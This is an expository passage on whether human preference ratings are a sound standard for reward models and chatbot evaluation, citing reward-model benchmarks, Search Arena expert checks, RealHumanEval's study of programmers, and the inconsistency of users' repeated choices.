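*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models separately on human preference and on correctness, because the two can conflict. According to the project's announcement, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the preference set contains 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and the correctness set contains 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all of which can be checked. A developer can therefore see whether a reward model favors correct answers or only popular ones. However, to decide which test scores are most useful, the researchers trained language models with the reward models and had people vote on the results, so the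 final standard was again human preference.

Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the answer a user prefers on Search Arena as the correct one, partly because only the user knows the purpose behind the question. In a check of 100 votes, experts agreed with users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreements may have been users' mistakes, while in others the experts may have misunderstood what the user needed.

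Developers can learn what most users want only if the voters resemble those users. Chatbot Arena's designers expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. These voters' tastes may differ from those of people who use a chatbot at work.

People can also prefer help that doesn't improve their results. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. They randomly assigned each programmer one of seven language models or none. The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted suggested code or copied code from a chat, and compared this with how many tasks the programmers completed and how quickly.

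Programmers who accepted or copied more code tended to rate the model as more helpful, but they did not reliably perform better. Models that scored higher on standard coding tests made programmers more productive, especially by reducing time spent on tasks. For these tasks, whether a model's code worked was a better guide to its benefit than whether people took its suggestions. However, accepting a suggestion differs from choosing between two answers, and each programmer used only one model. About 80% of the programmers were computer science students, and the session was too short to show whether a model helped them learn or write code that was easier to maintain.

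In matters of taste, the user's own stable choice is plausibly the standard, which is an objection to looking for outside evidence. If someone always prefers the short answer about the necklace, no expert can show that the choice is wrong. But a single rating may not reveal the stable choice. The instructions in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let users apply their own standard and did not suggest that personalized answers were better, yet users repeated only 68% of their choices. If users had a usual preference and occasionally departed from it, about one rating in five would be wrong even by their own standard. Some preferences might instead have formed only when users were asked, in which case those comparisons may have no stable choice to measure.

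A developer can also check ratings against behavior, since Ghafouri and colleagues expect a genuine preference to predict what a person does. For example, the developer could see whether people who say they prefer short answers stop reading long ones early.

Raters can consistently prefer an answer because of a factual mistake, as do the raters who believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Researchers could separate mistakes from taste by pointing out the false claim and letting the raters choose again. Raters who wanted accurate information should switch to the other answer, while those who just enjoyed the first one might keep it.
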